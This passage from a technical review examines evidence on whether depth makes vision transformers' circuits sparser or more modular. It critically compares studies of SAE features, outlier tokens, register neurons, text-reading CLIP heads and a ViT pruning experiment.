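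Most features had low scores, and a smaller group had clearly higher ones. Ro and colleagues called the first group local and the second global. They subtracted each group's contribution from the final layer of three CLIP models, then trained a linear classifier on what was left:

| CLIP model | Blocks | Global features | ImageNet accuracy, nothing removed | Global removed | Local removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
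| B/16 | 12 | 29% | 74.8% | 75.5% | 64.9% |
| L/14 | 24 | 15% | 80.8% | 81.3% | 78.3% |
| L/14, 336-pixel images | 24 | 32% | 80.7% | 82.1% | 82.9% |

The share of global features doesn't follow the number of blocks. The two 24-block models differ more from each other than B/16 does from one of them, and the boundary between local and global was set separately for each model. Removing the local features harmed classification less in the larger models, but lowered scores for labelling every pixel by 38% to 55% in all three.

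Ro and colleagues saw a similar trend in three other ViT families, where larger models lost less accuracy when the local features were removed. This doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because the models also differ in width and the layers came from different relative positions. For DINOv2, they used layer 11 of 12, layer 23 of 24 and layer 40 of 40. Since global features become more common towards the output, at least in CLIP ViT-L/14, using relatively later layers in the larger models could produce the same trend.

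### From single classes to groups of classes

Late features can also represent categories broader than a single ImageNet class. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained one SAE on the CLS token at each layer of a 40-layer DINOv2 model and used WordNet, a database of word meanings that places every ImageNet class in a tree of broader categories.

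To calculate each feature's coverage, they found the smallest WordNet category that contains all the classes the feature responds to, then divided the number of those classes by the total number of ImageNet classes in the category. A feature that responds only to ImageNet's two whale classes has a coverage of 1. If it also responded to one unrelated class, the smallest common category would be much larger and the coverage would fall sharply.

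At layer 24, most features responded either to one class or to many dissimilar classes. An exception responded to seven species of bird and had a coverage of 0.119, since ImageNet has about 59 bird classes. Features with high coverage became more common in later layers. At layer 36, 90 features covered a category of several classes completely, including whales, warships and woodwind instruments. (Olson and colleagues write in their discussion that early layers align better with the hierarchy, but this contradicts their own results.)

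The 90 features are less than 1% of the SAE's 12,288. One of them, a whale feature, serves two classes and would appear in the circuits of both, which complicates the idea that late layers separate classes. In a modular network, such sharing might stay within related classes, but measuring when features are active doesn't show which decisions depend on them.

### Do late layers have sparser activations?

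Olson and colleagues found that an SAE needed more active features to describe DINOv2's CLS token in later layers, the opposite of what we would expect if late layers were sparser. In the early layers, the token held almost no information about the image, so an SAE could reconstruct it with very few features. As the token accumulated information, the reconstruction error also increased.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, published SAEs for all 12 layers of CLIP ViT-B/32 and a Base-sized DINO model. The average number of active features (L0) in five of the CLIP layers shows how differently the tokens behave:

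| Layer | L0, all tokens | L0, CLS token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,111 | 40 |
| 3 | 2,054 | 78 |
| 6 | 1,718 | 321 |
| 9 | 1,534 | 1,053 |
| 11 | 1,405 | 1,189 |

The SAEs in this table share the same sparsity penalty and explain about 98% of the variance. The first column mainly reflects image patches, because only one token in 50 is the CLS token. Patches therefore became denser at first and then somewhat sparser, while the CLS token became about 30 times as dense.

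In DINO, the CLS token already had 959 active features at layer 1 and 1,084 at layer 11, so the steep rise in CLIP isn't common to all ViTs.

Using different sparsity penalties at different layers can create a false trend in L0. At layer 2 of CLIP, Joseph and colleagues used a penalty five times as large, and L0 dropped to 718, but the SAE explained only 90.6% of the variance. In a separate set of patch-only SAEs, L0 was 855 at layer 9, 89 at layer 10 and 829 at layer 11. The layer 10 SAE had a much larger penalty than the other two and explained only 72% of the variance, compared with their 99%.

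*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* compares layers at equal reconstruction quality, which avoids this problem. Later layers generally needed more active features or a larger dictionary to leave 15% of the variance unexplained, except for the last two layers, which needed fewer.

Activations do not become steadily sparser from early to late layers, and those for the CLS token often become less sparse. Measurements of activation sparsity are only indirect evidence about circuit sparsity.

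### Causal effects by layer in language models

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed individual features at different layers on a large scale, though in language models rather than ViTs. They studied features that respond to a single word or its close variants because it is clear what such a feature should do.

The tests covered seven combinations of a model and a set of SAEs, 208 layers in all. In 178 of those layers, setting these features to zero lowered the logit of the corresponding word significantly more than removing comparable features did.

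In Gemma-2-2B, a model with 26 layers, removing a feature lowered the word's logit more in late layers than in early ones. With one set of SAEs, the average reduction was 0.006 for features in the first quarter of the network and 0.182 for features in the last quarter. With another set, the reductions were 0.020 and 0.262. However, early removals disrupted the later layers 7 to 16 times more than late removals did.

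Part of that ratio may come from the number of layers that follow each feature. A feature in the first quarter of the network has about 22 layers after it, while one in the last quarter has about three. If the total adds up disruption over all later layers, early features would score about seven times higher than late ones even if both disrupted each later layer equally.

Late features also have fewer layers between them and the output that can compensate for an intervention. The same could be true in a ViT, whatever its total depth. But word-specific features in GPT-2 Small were concentrated in the first layer, where they reflect the input, whereas class-specific features in ViTs appear late. The comparison therefore supports a general difference between early and late interventions, but not a common order in which specialised features appear.

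The choice of SAE also mattered. Removing a feature left the word close to its original rank among the model's predictions in 96% to 98% of cases with LlamaScope SAEs, compared with 62% to 71% with most GemmaScope SAEs. The two families were trained on different language models, but Cho and colleagues also found differences between SAEs trained on the same model. A study of ViTs would therefore need to use the same SAE training method at every depth.

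### What a comparison of depths would have to show

Even if features clearly become more class-specific in later layers, that wouldn't show that adding layers strengthens the trend. The last block of any classifier feeds the classification head, so training pushes that block's features towards class differences whether it is block 6, 12 or 24. Networks of different depths could therefore show the same trend from first block to last, with none more modular than another.

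Extrapolating from a trend across one model's layers could even give the wrong effect of depth on sparsity. The last two layers of the Base-sized models needed fewer active features than the layers before them. If only the last two layers of any ViT are sparser in this way, they make up 2 of 12 layers in a Base model but 2 of 24 in a network twice as deep, so the average layer of the deeper network could be less sparse.

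Comparing blocks at the same relative position, such as block 3 of 12 and block 6 of 24, can help distinguish the effects of layer position from those of network depth. The invented numbers below show three possible results for a score that is higher when the circuits of different classes are better separated.

| Relative position | 12 blocks | 24 blocks: same trend, stretched | 24 blocks: same trend, finished early | 24 blocks: stronger separation |
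|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

If the trend stretches with depth, the two networks match at every relative position. If it finishes early in the deeper network, comparing them only at 50% depth would suggest a large benefit from depth, although both end at the same level. Only the last column shows the deeper network reaching greater separation than the shallower one ever does.

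The studies of single models cover networks with 12, 24 and 40 blocks, but their results can't be compared in such a table because each study measures something different: the overlap of circuits, whether a feature is active near its cause, or the fit with WordNet. Even with a shared measure, a difference between networks would be evidence of an effect of depth only if it were larger than the variation between training runs.

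## Comparisons between models of different depth and size

Most studies that compare ViTs of several sizes use the standard models, such as Base and Large, which differ in width as well as depth, and often in training. One study varied only the number of layers, but it used a language model and counted active neurons instead of extracting circuits.

### Small, Base and Large ViTs

*Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) compares pretrained ViT-S/16, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 block by block on ImageNet. ViT-S and ViT-B have 12 blocks each, and ViT-L has 24.

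Krishna Kumar measured how similar an image's patches are to one another by subtracting the image's average patch vector from every patch, then averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs of patches. The average similarity stayed close to zero over a stretch of blocks that Krishna Kumar calls the plateau, which lasted 6 blocks in Small, 12 in Base and 14 in Large.

Krishna Kumar concludes that greater depth extends the plateau. But the plateau is six blocks longer in Base than in Small, which is equally deep, and only two blocks longer in Large than in Base, although Large has 12 more blocks.

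The lengths also depend on what counts as close to zero. The paper's block-by-block similarities give different plateaus at different thresholds:

| Similarity below | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.02 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 12 | 14 |
| 0.07 | 6 | 12 | 20 |

With a threshold of 0.01, the plateau covers exactly half of each network. With 0.02, Base and Large have the same plateau despite their different depths.

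A few unusually long vectors could also end a plateau. Subtracting the average makes the 196 patch vectors add up to zero, so if they were all equally long afterward, their average similarity would be −1/195, or about −0.005. But suppose that before the subtraction, 195 patches have length 2, one has length 100, and all point in unrelated directions. Subtracting the average then gives the 195 short vectors a shared component, and the average similarity rises to about 0.05. Many ViTs contain such outlier tokens, so the plateau might simply end at the block where they appear.

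Krishna Kumar's main argument that Base is better organised than Large concerns neural collapse, a geometric pattern in the last layer of well-trained classifiers. Images of the same class move towards their class average, and the class averages spread out until they are evenly spaced. Four measures describe how far this has gone:

| Measure | Better if | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
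| NC1: spread within each class | Lower | 0.546 | 0.510 | 0.468 |
| NC2: departure from even spacing | Lower | 3.420 | 1.679 | 4.173 |
| NC3: match between classifier weights and class averages | Higher | 0.775 | 0.679 | 0.820 |
| NC4: decision margin | Higher | 0.117 | 0.195 | 0.182 |

Base does better on NC2 and NC4, and Large does better on NC1 and NC3. Elsewhere, the paper gives quite different values for the final layer. NC2 is 0.486 for Base and 0.541 for Large, a much smaller gap, and Large does better on NC4, with 0.876 against 0.808 for Base.

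Even a clear result on NC2 would show little about circuits. When class averages are evenly spaced, the final vectors are easy to tell apart, but the same attention heads could have produced the vectors for every class.

Krishna Kumar also trained a linear classifier on the CLS token after each block. Large took about ten more layers than Base to reach 60% accuracy, which Krishna Kumar sees as a sign of wasted depth. Matching the blocks by relative position gives a different impression:

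| Relative position | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18.7% | 18.8% | 20.7% |
| 50% | 29.0% | 32.9% | 39.8% |
| 75% | 45.9% | 60.4% | 52.8% |
| 100% | 78.8% | 84.2% | 85.5% |

Large is more accurate than Base halfway through the blocks, less accurate at three quarters, and slightly more accurate at the end. This roughly fits the idea that a deeper network spreads the same progression over more blocks. At three quarters, the two 12-block models differ by 14.5 points, about twice the difference between Base and Large. The final accuracies don't support the paper's opening claim that deeper ViTs often perform worse.

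The study included only one model of each size, and its confidence intervals cover variation between images, not between training runs. Krishna Kumar extracted no circuits and describes the findings as correlational.

### Active neurons in deeper and wider transformers

Li, You and colleagues (2022) found in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* that trained transformers use few of their MLP neurons at a time. To count active neurons in a ViT, they replaced GELU with ReLU, which outputs exact zeros. This lowered accuracy on ImageNet-21k (14 million images in 21,000 classes) only slightly, from 47.78% to 47.58%. In the trained ViT-B/16, 6.3% of neurons were active on average, or about 194 of the 3,072 in each block. Before training, about half of a network's neurons are active.

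Li and colleagues tested depth and width separately in T5, a language model. When they changed only the number of layers, the deepest model was the sparsest. In many of the middle layers of the 32-layer model, less than 1% of neurons were active, while every layer of the shallower models had more than 1% active. When they changed only the number of MLP neurons per layer, wider models activated a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them.

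The share of active neurons and their total number can also change by different proportions when depth changes. Suppose a 12-layer model has 3,072 neurons per layer with 3% active, and a 32-layer model has layers of the same size with 1% active. The share falls by two thirds, but the total falls only from about 1,100 to 980.

Li and colleagues compared ViTs only by overall size. All of the models had sparse activations, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of depth and width. The evidence that extra layers alone make activations sparser therefore comes from T5.

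### Sparse activations without meaningful labels

ViTs can have sparse activations even when trained on random labels, so sparsity alone doesn't show that a network has found meaningful features and uses only the few that apply to each image. Li and colleagues tested this by training ViTs on ImageNet-21k with some or all of the labels replaced by random ones. Activations became sparser as the share of random labels rose to 70%. When all the labels were random, early layers became sparser still and later ones denser, but fewer than 10% of neurons were active in any layer.

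Replacing the images with random pixels also left fewer than 10% of neurons active in every layer. In a final experiment, Li and colleagues combined random images with random labels and never showed the network the same image twice, so it couldn't memorise the answers. Some middle layers then had 10% to 20% of their neurons active, more than usual but still far below the 50% active at the start of training.

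Li and colleagues suggest that the training process itself causes much of the sparsity. Consider a network whose output is f = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ is the activation of neuron j and vⱼ is the vector of its output weights. If y is the target and the loss is L = ½‖f − y‖², the effect of an active neuron i on the loss is:

∂L/∂aᵢ = Σⱼ aⱼ⟨vⱼ, vᵢ⟩ − ⟨y, vᵢ⟩

At the start of training, the output weights are random and unrelated to one another and to the target, so every term averages to zero except the j = i term, aᵢ‖vᵢ‖², which is always positive. Lowering the activation of an active neuron therefore reduces the loss on average, whatever the target is. Intuitively, this is because an untrained neuron only adds noise to the output.

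Li and colleagues prove a similar result for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. But the proofs cover only the start of training, and the experiments show that labels and images also affect how sparse each layer becomes.

Sparse activations are therefore weak evidence of meaningful structure, because they also appear in networks that had nothing meaningful to learn.

### Whether people can interpret the units of larger models

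Neurons in larger networks might also be easier to understand, because having more neurons reduces the need for superposition. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this idea with human participants.

Each trial was about one unit in a network. Participants saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new images activated it more, so guessing would be right half the time. Zimmermann and colleagues collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units from nine models, and 76,000 of these passed their quality checks.

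When the examples were natural photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model, from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Most differences between the models were not statistically significant, and the ViT and ConvNeXt models scored lower than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine. Models trained on more images didn't score higher either.

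The only ViTs in the study were a ViT-B trained on ImageNet and a CLIP ViT-B, both with 12 blocks. The convolutional networks differed in depth, but most also differed in other parts of their design. The study is therefore good evidence that larger vision models don't automatically have clearer neurons, but it can't show how depth affects ViTs.

Zimmermann and colleagues also found no meaningful relationship between how rarely a unit is active and how easy it is to understand. In most models, a layer's position had little effect on how well participants understood its units. The exceptions were the two CLIP models, a ViT and a convolutional network, whose later layers were easier to understand. In this study, training data affected the trend across layers more than model size did.

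The 80% figure overstates how well people understand the units, because people chose between the two most extreme images in the dataset. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the convolutional networks with slightly less extreme images, accuracy dropped sharply. The test also covers only single units, so larger models could still have clearer SAE features or smaller circuits.

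### Outlier tokens

In one family of ViTs, models with 12 blocks differ clearly from deeper ones. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 2% of the patch tokens in a 40-block DINOv2 model have roughly ten times the usual length, or norm. These outliers mostly appear on patches that resemble their neighbours, such as plain background.

The model seems to use the outlier tokens to store information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on one token per image. The classifiers identified types of aircraft with 17.1% accuracy from an ordinary patch, 79.1% from an outlier and 87.3% from the CLS token. The outliers had lost much of their local information. A classifier identified an ordinary patch's position in the image 41.7% of the time, but an outlier's only 22.8%.

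Darcet and colleagues examined six sizes of DINOv2 and found outliers in Large, Huge and giant, but not in Tiny, Small or Base. This difference could reflect a threshold in depth, since in the standard designs the three smaller sizes have 12 blocks and the others have at least 24. It could instead be due to width, since Large is also wider than Base.

In other model families, outliers can appear with only 12 blocks. Darcet and colleagues found them in the Base models of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, a family trained on image labels. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated much of that study and also found outliers in DeiT-III Small. In the repeat, OpenCLIP Base had at least as many outliers as OpenCLIP Huge, which has 32 blocks.

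Training also matters. In the 40-block DINOv2 model, outliers appear around layer 15, and only after a third of training.

Comparing models also requires a consistent definition of an outlier. Darcet and colleagues classified DINOv2 tokens with a norm above 150 as outliers and noted that the right cutoff can vary between models. In some of their tests, Baxevanakis and colleagues instead used the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in each model, which finds outliers in every model by design. They also noted that a patch can attract unusually strong attention without having a high norm, as happened in DINOv2-L.

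### The neurons that create the outliers

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid et al., 2025) traces the high-norm outlier patches in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to a small group of neurons, called register neurons. The high norms appear after the MLP in layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons are consistently very active on the outlier patches.

To test whether these neurons cause the outliers, Jiang and colleagues chose a patch at random. They set each register neuron to its highest activation on that patch and to zero everywhere else. The outlier and the CLS token's attention both moved to the chosen patch. The same intervention on random neurons had little effect.

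OpenCLIP's performance depends on the outliers, but they don't have to be on image patches. Setting the register neurons to zero lowered its zero-shot performance on ImageNet by about 20%. When Jiang and colleagues instead moved the outliers to an extra token outside the image, accuracy stayed at 71.3%.

This is strong evidence that a tiny group of components can have a distinct causal effect. Ten neurons make up less than 0.03% of the MLP neurons in a Base-sized ViT. Jiang and colleagues found a similar mechanism in DINOv2-L/14, which has 24 blocks, but didn't test whether the group becomes smaller or more distinct as blocks are added.

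The register neurons also seem to work on images of all kinds rather than one class, so they support the second part of the claim about depth, that components group by their effects. They don't show that different classes use separate parts of the network.

### Heads that read text in CLIP models

A more specialised group of attention heads, which makes models vulnerable to typographic attacks, appears in models of very different sizes. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) looked for these heads in five OpenCLIP models: ViT-B, L, H, G and bigG. The first three have 12, 24 and 32 blocks, and the other two are deeper still.

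Hufe and colleagues added misleading words to photographs. They trained two linear classifiers on the CLS token after each layer, one to identify the word and one to identify the object. In all five models, accuracy for the word stayed low in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half, ending above 99%. Accuracy for the object rose gradually.

The sharp rise occurs across the layers within each model, so it isn't evidence of a threshold in network depth. If anything, the results suggest that a deeper CLIP model starts reading text at a later block but at a similar fraction of its total depth.

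To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues measured how much of the CLS token's attention to the image went to patches with text:

score of a head = attention from CLS to text patches / attention from CLS to all patches

In ViT-B, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all of them in the second half of the network.

Next, Hufe and colleagues went through the heads from highest to lowest score. They switched off each head's contribution to the CLS token and kept it off if this improved accuracy on images with misleading words. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row brought no improvement.

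The resulting groups contained at most 10.1% of each model's heads. Switching them off improved accuracy on the attacked images used for the search by more than 20% in all five models and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1%. In another test, Hufe and colleagues left the heads on but shifted the CLS token's attention from the patches to itself, which made the attacks less effective. Shifting it back made them more effective.

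These are some of the best results on separable groups of heads in ViTs, because the groups have a known function and the effect holds at several model sizes. Hufe and colleagues call the groups circuits, but they tested what happens without these heads, not whether the heads can read text on their own. The results also cover only one function, reading text, which may be unusually easy to separate from recognising objects.

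The 10.1% limit can't show whether larger models have sparser circuits, partly because the search stops after ten unhelpful heads. Ten heads are 7% of the 144 in Base but only 2% of the 512 in Huge, so the search can end after checking a much smaller share of a larger model. This could make the larger model's text-reading group look sparser than it is.

### Circuit size in Pythia language models

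The nearest example of a direct comparison of circuit sizes comes from language models. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) extracted circuits from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. These models are very small by current standards, but they have the advantage of similar designs and the same training data.

Tigges and colleagues chose four tasks that even small models can learn. In one, the model reads that John and Mary went to a store and that John gave a drink to someone, and has to name Mary. The others are choosing a later year, matching a verb to its subject and choosing a pronoun. For each task, they used EAP-IG to score the edges, then looked for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

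Larger models tended to have circuits with more nodes (attention heads and MLPs). The correlation between model size and the number of nodes was 0.9 for the years task, 0.72 for both the names and verbs tasks, and 0.6 for the pronouns task. With so few models, the lower correlations are only weak evidence of a trend.

Larger models seem to use the same method as smaller ones, and their extra nodes may come from spreading the same steps over more components. On the task with names, models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters used broadly the same steps and similar kinds of heads, although the 160-million-parameter model lacked one kind. All but the 70-million-parameter model also reached similar performance.

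If sparsity means having few nodes, this result goes against the idea that larger models have sparser circuits. Their circuits could still make up a smaller share of the network.

The search method may also explain part of the increase. EAP-IG found much larger circuits in ViT-B than an exact search did. If its estimates are worse in larger models, it could add unnecessary nodes to their circuits. The larger Pythia models differ from the smaller ones in both depth and width, so even an exact search wouldn't show whether the number of layers caused the trend.

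Of all these comparisons, only the T5 experiment isolated depth:

| Study | Models | What differed | What researchers measured | Was depth isolated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna Kumar | ViT-S, B and L (12, 12 and 24 blocks) | Width from S to B; depth and width from B to L | Patch similarity, neural collapse, classifier accuracy | No |
| Li and colleagues, T5 | Language models with up to 32 layers | Number of layers, with the rest of the design fixed | Active neurons | Yes, but not in a ViT |
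| Li and colleagues, ViT | ViTs of several sizes | Overall size | Active neurons | No |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | Nine vision models, including two 12-block ViTs | Design, size, training data and method | How well people understand units | No |
| Darcet and colleagues | Six sizes of DINOv2, up to 40 blocks | Depth and width | Outlier tokens | No |
| Baxevanakis and colleagues | DINO, DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III | Depth, width and training | Outlier tokens | No |
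| Jiang and colleagues | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and DINOv2-L/14 (12 and 24 blocks) | Depth, width and training | Effects of register neurons | No |
| Hufe and colleagues | Five OpenCLIP models with 12 or more blocks | Depth and width | Effects of text-reading heads | No |
| Tigges and colleagues | Pythia, 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters | Depth and width | Number of nodes in circuits | No |

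## Training experiments that alter sparsity or modularity at fixed depth

Researchers can change how a network is organised without adding blocks, for example by removing weights from a trained ViT or by adding a term to its training loss. Such experiments show which kinds of sparsity and modularity tend to change together. (Stochastic depth, which randomly skips blocks during training, also keeps the number of blocks fixed, but it mainly affects whether blocks repeat one another's work.)

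The most detailed experiment of this kind is the pruning study by Zhang, in which the weights of a 12-block ViT became more modular but its class circuits did not separate.

### Pruning a vision transformer

Zhang started with DeiT-III B/16, which classifies 83.7% of ImageNet images correctly, and pruned it with a method called Wanda. Wanda gives the weight from input j to output i this score:

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂

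Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its absolute value by ‖X_j‖₂, the norm of its input j over a sample of images. For each output, it sets the weights with the lowest scores to zero. For example, a weight of 0.5 whose input has a norm of 1 scores 0.5, and a weight of 0.2 whose input has a norm of 10 scores 2, so Wanda removes the first weight before the second. Magnitude pruning ignores the inputs, so it would remove the second weight first.

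Pruning lowers accuracy, so Zhang trained each pruned model for two more epochs while holding the removed weights at zero. Some models were trained on the image labels and others to match the original model's predictions (distillation). After training on labels, the model with 70% of its weights removed reached 80.4% accuracy, and the one with 90% removed reached 61.5%.

The extra training can itself change how a network works. As a control, Zhang gave the unpruned model the same two epochs of training on labels, which lowered its accuracy to 81.6%. Distillation doesn't need a separate control, because the unpruned model already matches its own predictions and has nothing to learn from them.

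The control changes the interpretation of several results. For example, Zhang measured how well the most important units in the last block distinguish their class from the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell from 0.853 in the original model to 0.773 in the control, which was finetuned but not pruned. It was 0.791 after 70% pruning and training on labels, so finetuning caused the drop and pruning slightly reversed it. In DeiT-B, a second 12-block model, pruning lowered the score further, so its effect on single units isn't consistent.

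### More modular weights, but no smaller circuits

Zhang extracted circuits for 100 ImageNet classes and compared the models at the same level of agreement between each model's circuits and its own decisions. In the table, "separation" is the average Jaccard overlap between circuits for related classes minus the average for unrelated ones.

| Model | Modularity gap | Circuit size | Shared core | Separation |
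|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.27 | 15.0% of nodes | 2.66% of nodes | 0.023 |
| 70% pruned, labels | 0.54 | +0.75 points | +0.24 points | 0.023 |
| 70% pruned, distilled | 0.55 | +0.57 points | +0.16 points | 0.024 |
| 90% pruned, labels | 1.03 | +0.72 points | +0.44 points | 0.024 |
| 90% pruned, distilled | 1.03 | +0.84 points | +0.45 points | 0.022 |

The modularity gap almost quadrupled, while the circuits became slightly larger. The average circuit in the original model had about 11,100 nodes, and pruning added roughly 400 to 600. Finetuning explains only part of this increase. After 70% pruning and training on labels, circuits were 0.58 points larger than in the finetuned control (95% interval 0.28 to 0.89).

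The circuits also overlapped as much as before pruning. In the original model, their shared core contains nearly 2,000 nodes, about 14 times as many as for random circuits of the same size. The core grew slightly after pruning, whereas it should have shrunk if pruning had given each class its own part of the network.

Circuits in the pruned models contain far fewer weights, but only because the whole model has fewer. The average circuit holds 22.8% of the weights in the original model, and circuits in the pruned models hold 0.9 to 2 points more of the weights that remain. With 70% of the weights gone, a circuit with 24% of the remaining ones has about 7% of the original model's weights, less than a third as many as the average circuit had before pruning.

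The gap rose mainly because of which weights were removed, rather than how large and small weights were arranged among the survivors. Zhang also compared each pruned model with copies that shuffled only the surviving weights and left the zeros in place. Measured against these copies, the gap was 0.33 after both 10% and 70% pruning, about 0.36 after 80%, and about 0.48 after 90%.

Very small clusters may also have contributed. The procedure divides each MLP into 12 clusters, and every cluster counts equally in the normalised cut. In the original model, 20% of the clusters contain less than 1% of an MLP's nodes, compared with about 40% in the pruned models. A few tiny, isolated clusters could improve the score even if most of the MLP remains highly interconnected.

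Within the original model, the gap falls from 0.45 in the first three blocks to 0.12 in the last. Structural modularity therefore decreases towards the output, while features and circuits become more class-specific.

### Why pruned circuits might need extra nodes

The larger circuits in the 70%-pruned model aren't explained by pruning spreading each class over more neurons. Zhang tested this by training classifiers on the most informative MLP neurons of each block. With eight neurons from an early block, the classifiers scored 0.880 in the pruned model and 0.884 in the finetuned control, where 1 is perfect. Scores in later blocks did not differ. At 90% pruning, early blocks did lose some class information.

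Another possibility is that pruned models are more fragile. When Zhang replaced a random 10% of nodes with their averages, the unpruned DeiT-B kept 58% of its accuracy, compared with 35% after 70% pruning and 7% after 90%. A circuit in a fragile model may need extra nodes to keep the network working normally.

Resample ablation, which uses activations from an image of another class instead of averages, gave mixed support for this explanation. In a 20-class comparison using distilled models, the circuits at 70% were still 1.09 points larger than the original ones. At 90%, the difference was 0.18 points, and its interval included zero. The extra nodes at 90% may therefore be largely a product of mean ablation.

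### Restoring the weights of one class

A circuit found with a trained mask might only reflect how the researcher searched for it. To test whether the circuits identify connections that the model needs, Zhang pruned 70% of the weights without retraining. Average accuracy on the 100 classes fell to 70%. For each class, Zhang then restored the removed weights that connect nodes in that class's original circuit.

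On average, this restored 3.6% of the weights in the blocks, or about 3 million. Accuracy on the class rose to 84%, and restoration undid 93% of the damage, measured by the change in the class's log-probability. Restoring weights between random sets of nodes undid at most 22% of the damage.

Because the random sets might have contained less important weights, Zhang also ran a stricter comparison, restoring equal numbers of weights with similar pruning scores in the same layers, either inside or outside the circuit. Restoring weights inside the circuit undid 94% of the damage, compared with 8% for those outside, and it undid more for all 100 classes. In DeiT-B, the figures were 79% and 13%.

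Zhang also chose weights without a circuit, using Wanda scores calculated only from images of the class. These weights undid 65% of the damage, compared with 95% for the circuit in the same test. Circuit extraction therefore provided information that a simple score per weight did not.

This is good causal evidence that the circuits matter, but it doesn't show that they are separate. Restoring one class's circuit also raised accuracy on other classes by an average of 4.1 points, as we would expect if their circuits share nodes.

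### How the extraction method affects the comparison

Several choices in the extraction procedure could have reversed or exaggerated the effect of pruning on circuit size. Zhang tested these alternatives:

| Alternative | Result with the alternative | Result with Zhang's method |
|---|---|---|
| Present all images of the class first, then the others | 90%-pruned circuits 6.1 points larger than the original ones | 1.5 points larger |
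| Let LayerNorm rescale the circuit freely | 90%-pruned circuits 2.3 points smaller | 0.3 points larger |
| Train circuits to distinguish all 1,000 classes | Shared core grows from 11.9% to 25.0% of nodes at 90% pruning | Grows from 2.7% to 3.1% |
| Match raw agreement instead of Cohen's κ | 90%-pruned circuits contain 14.2% of nodes | 15.9% |

The order of the images had a surprisingly large effect. When the class's own images always came first, the original model's circuits were smaller and less faithful, while those of the 90%-pruned model hardly changed. This order made pruning seem to enlarge circuits considerably and triple their shared core, from 1.09% to 3.54% of nodes.

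Repeating the extraction with another random seed wouldn't have exposed the problem. On six classes, the two models differed by 7.8 points with the sorted images and by 7.3 points with the same order and a new seed. Shuffling the images reduced the difference to 2.1 points, and a second shuffle gave 2.3.

The handling of LayerNorm affects the direction of the result. Zhang's clamp stops LayerNorm from amplifying a circuit's remaining signals when nodes are removed. On 20 classes, the 70%-pruned circuits were 0.77 points larger than the original circuits with the clamp and 0.18 points smaller without it. Neither difference measured without the clamp was statistically clear. The finding that pruned circuits are slightly larger therefore depends on the clamp, but pruning did not clearly shrink the circuits with or without it.

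Two extractions can select different nodes even with the same order of images: their circuits agreed in size but had a Jaccard overlap of 0.65. This is close to the variation that Żukowska and colleagues found among edge-based circuits, so Zhang compares the sizes of circuits and the shares they have in common rather than individual nodes.

How circuits are extracted can also affect conclusions drawn from their sizes. Classes with larger circuits in the original model tended to lose more accuracy after 90% pruning, even after accounting for other known factors, such as how confidently the model recognised them. For the label-trained Wanda model, this correlation was 0.41 with shuffled images and 0.22 with sorted ones.

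### The first version of the pruning study

The first version of Zhang's paper, from March 2026, also concluded that pruning doesn't make ViTs easier to interpret, but it reported a much larger change in the circuits. At 70% pruning, the circuits' share of the model's nodes rose from 29.0% to 41.6%, while their share of the original number of edges fell from 32.4% to 12.9%. Zhang called this "representation spreading" and took it to mean that pruning distributes a computation over more components.

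The later version no longer supports that account, since the increase is under one point and tests on single blocks found no spreading at 70%. One reason for the change is that the first comparison used the same sparsity penalty for every model without matching circuit fidelity. Circuit accuracy ranged from 89.1% in the original model to 92.3% after 10% pruning, so some circuits may have been larger partly because they were more accurate.

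More than half of the increase, 7.4 of 12.6 points, had already appeared after 10% pruning. Removing so few weights seems unlikely to have changed the network that much. The original model was also the only one without extra training, and the first version had no finetuned control to measure the effect of that training.

In the March results, an SAE left 0.75% of the variance in activations unexplained in the original model and 4.0% after 10% pruning. Finetuning accounts for nearly all of this increase, because the figure was 3.9% in the control, which was finetuned without pruning.

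Zhang also scored heat maps that show which pixels influenced a prediction, by revealing the highlighted pixels first and measuring how quickly the model's confidence rose. The score improved after light pruning, which Zhang tentatively attributed to a regularising effect. The later figures are 0.599 for the original model, 0.702 after 10% pruning and 0.708 for the finetuned control, so finetuning alone accounts for the whole improvement. Most of the improvement reflects greater confidence. When Zhang divided each score by the model's confidence on the full image, the original model scored 0.770 and the control 0.790.

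### Topographic training

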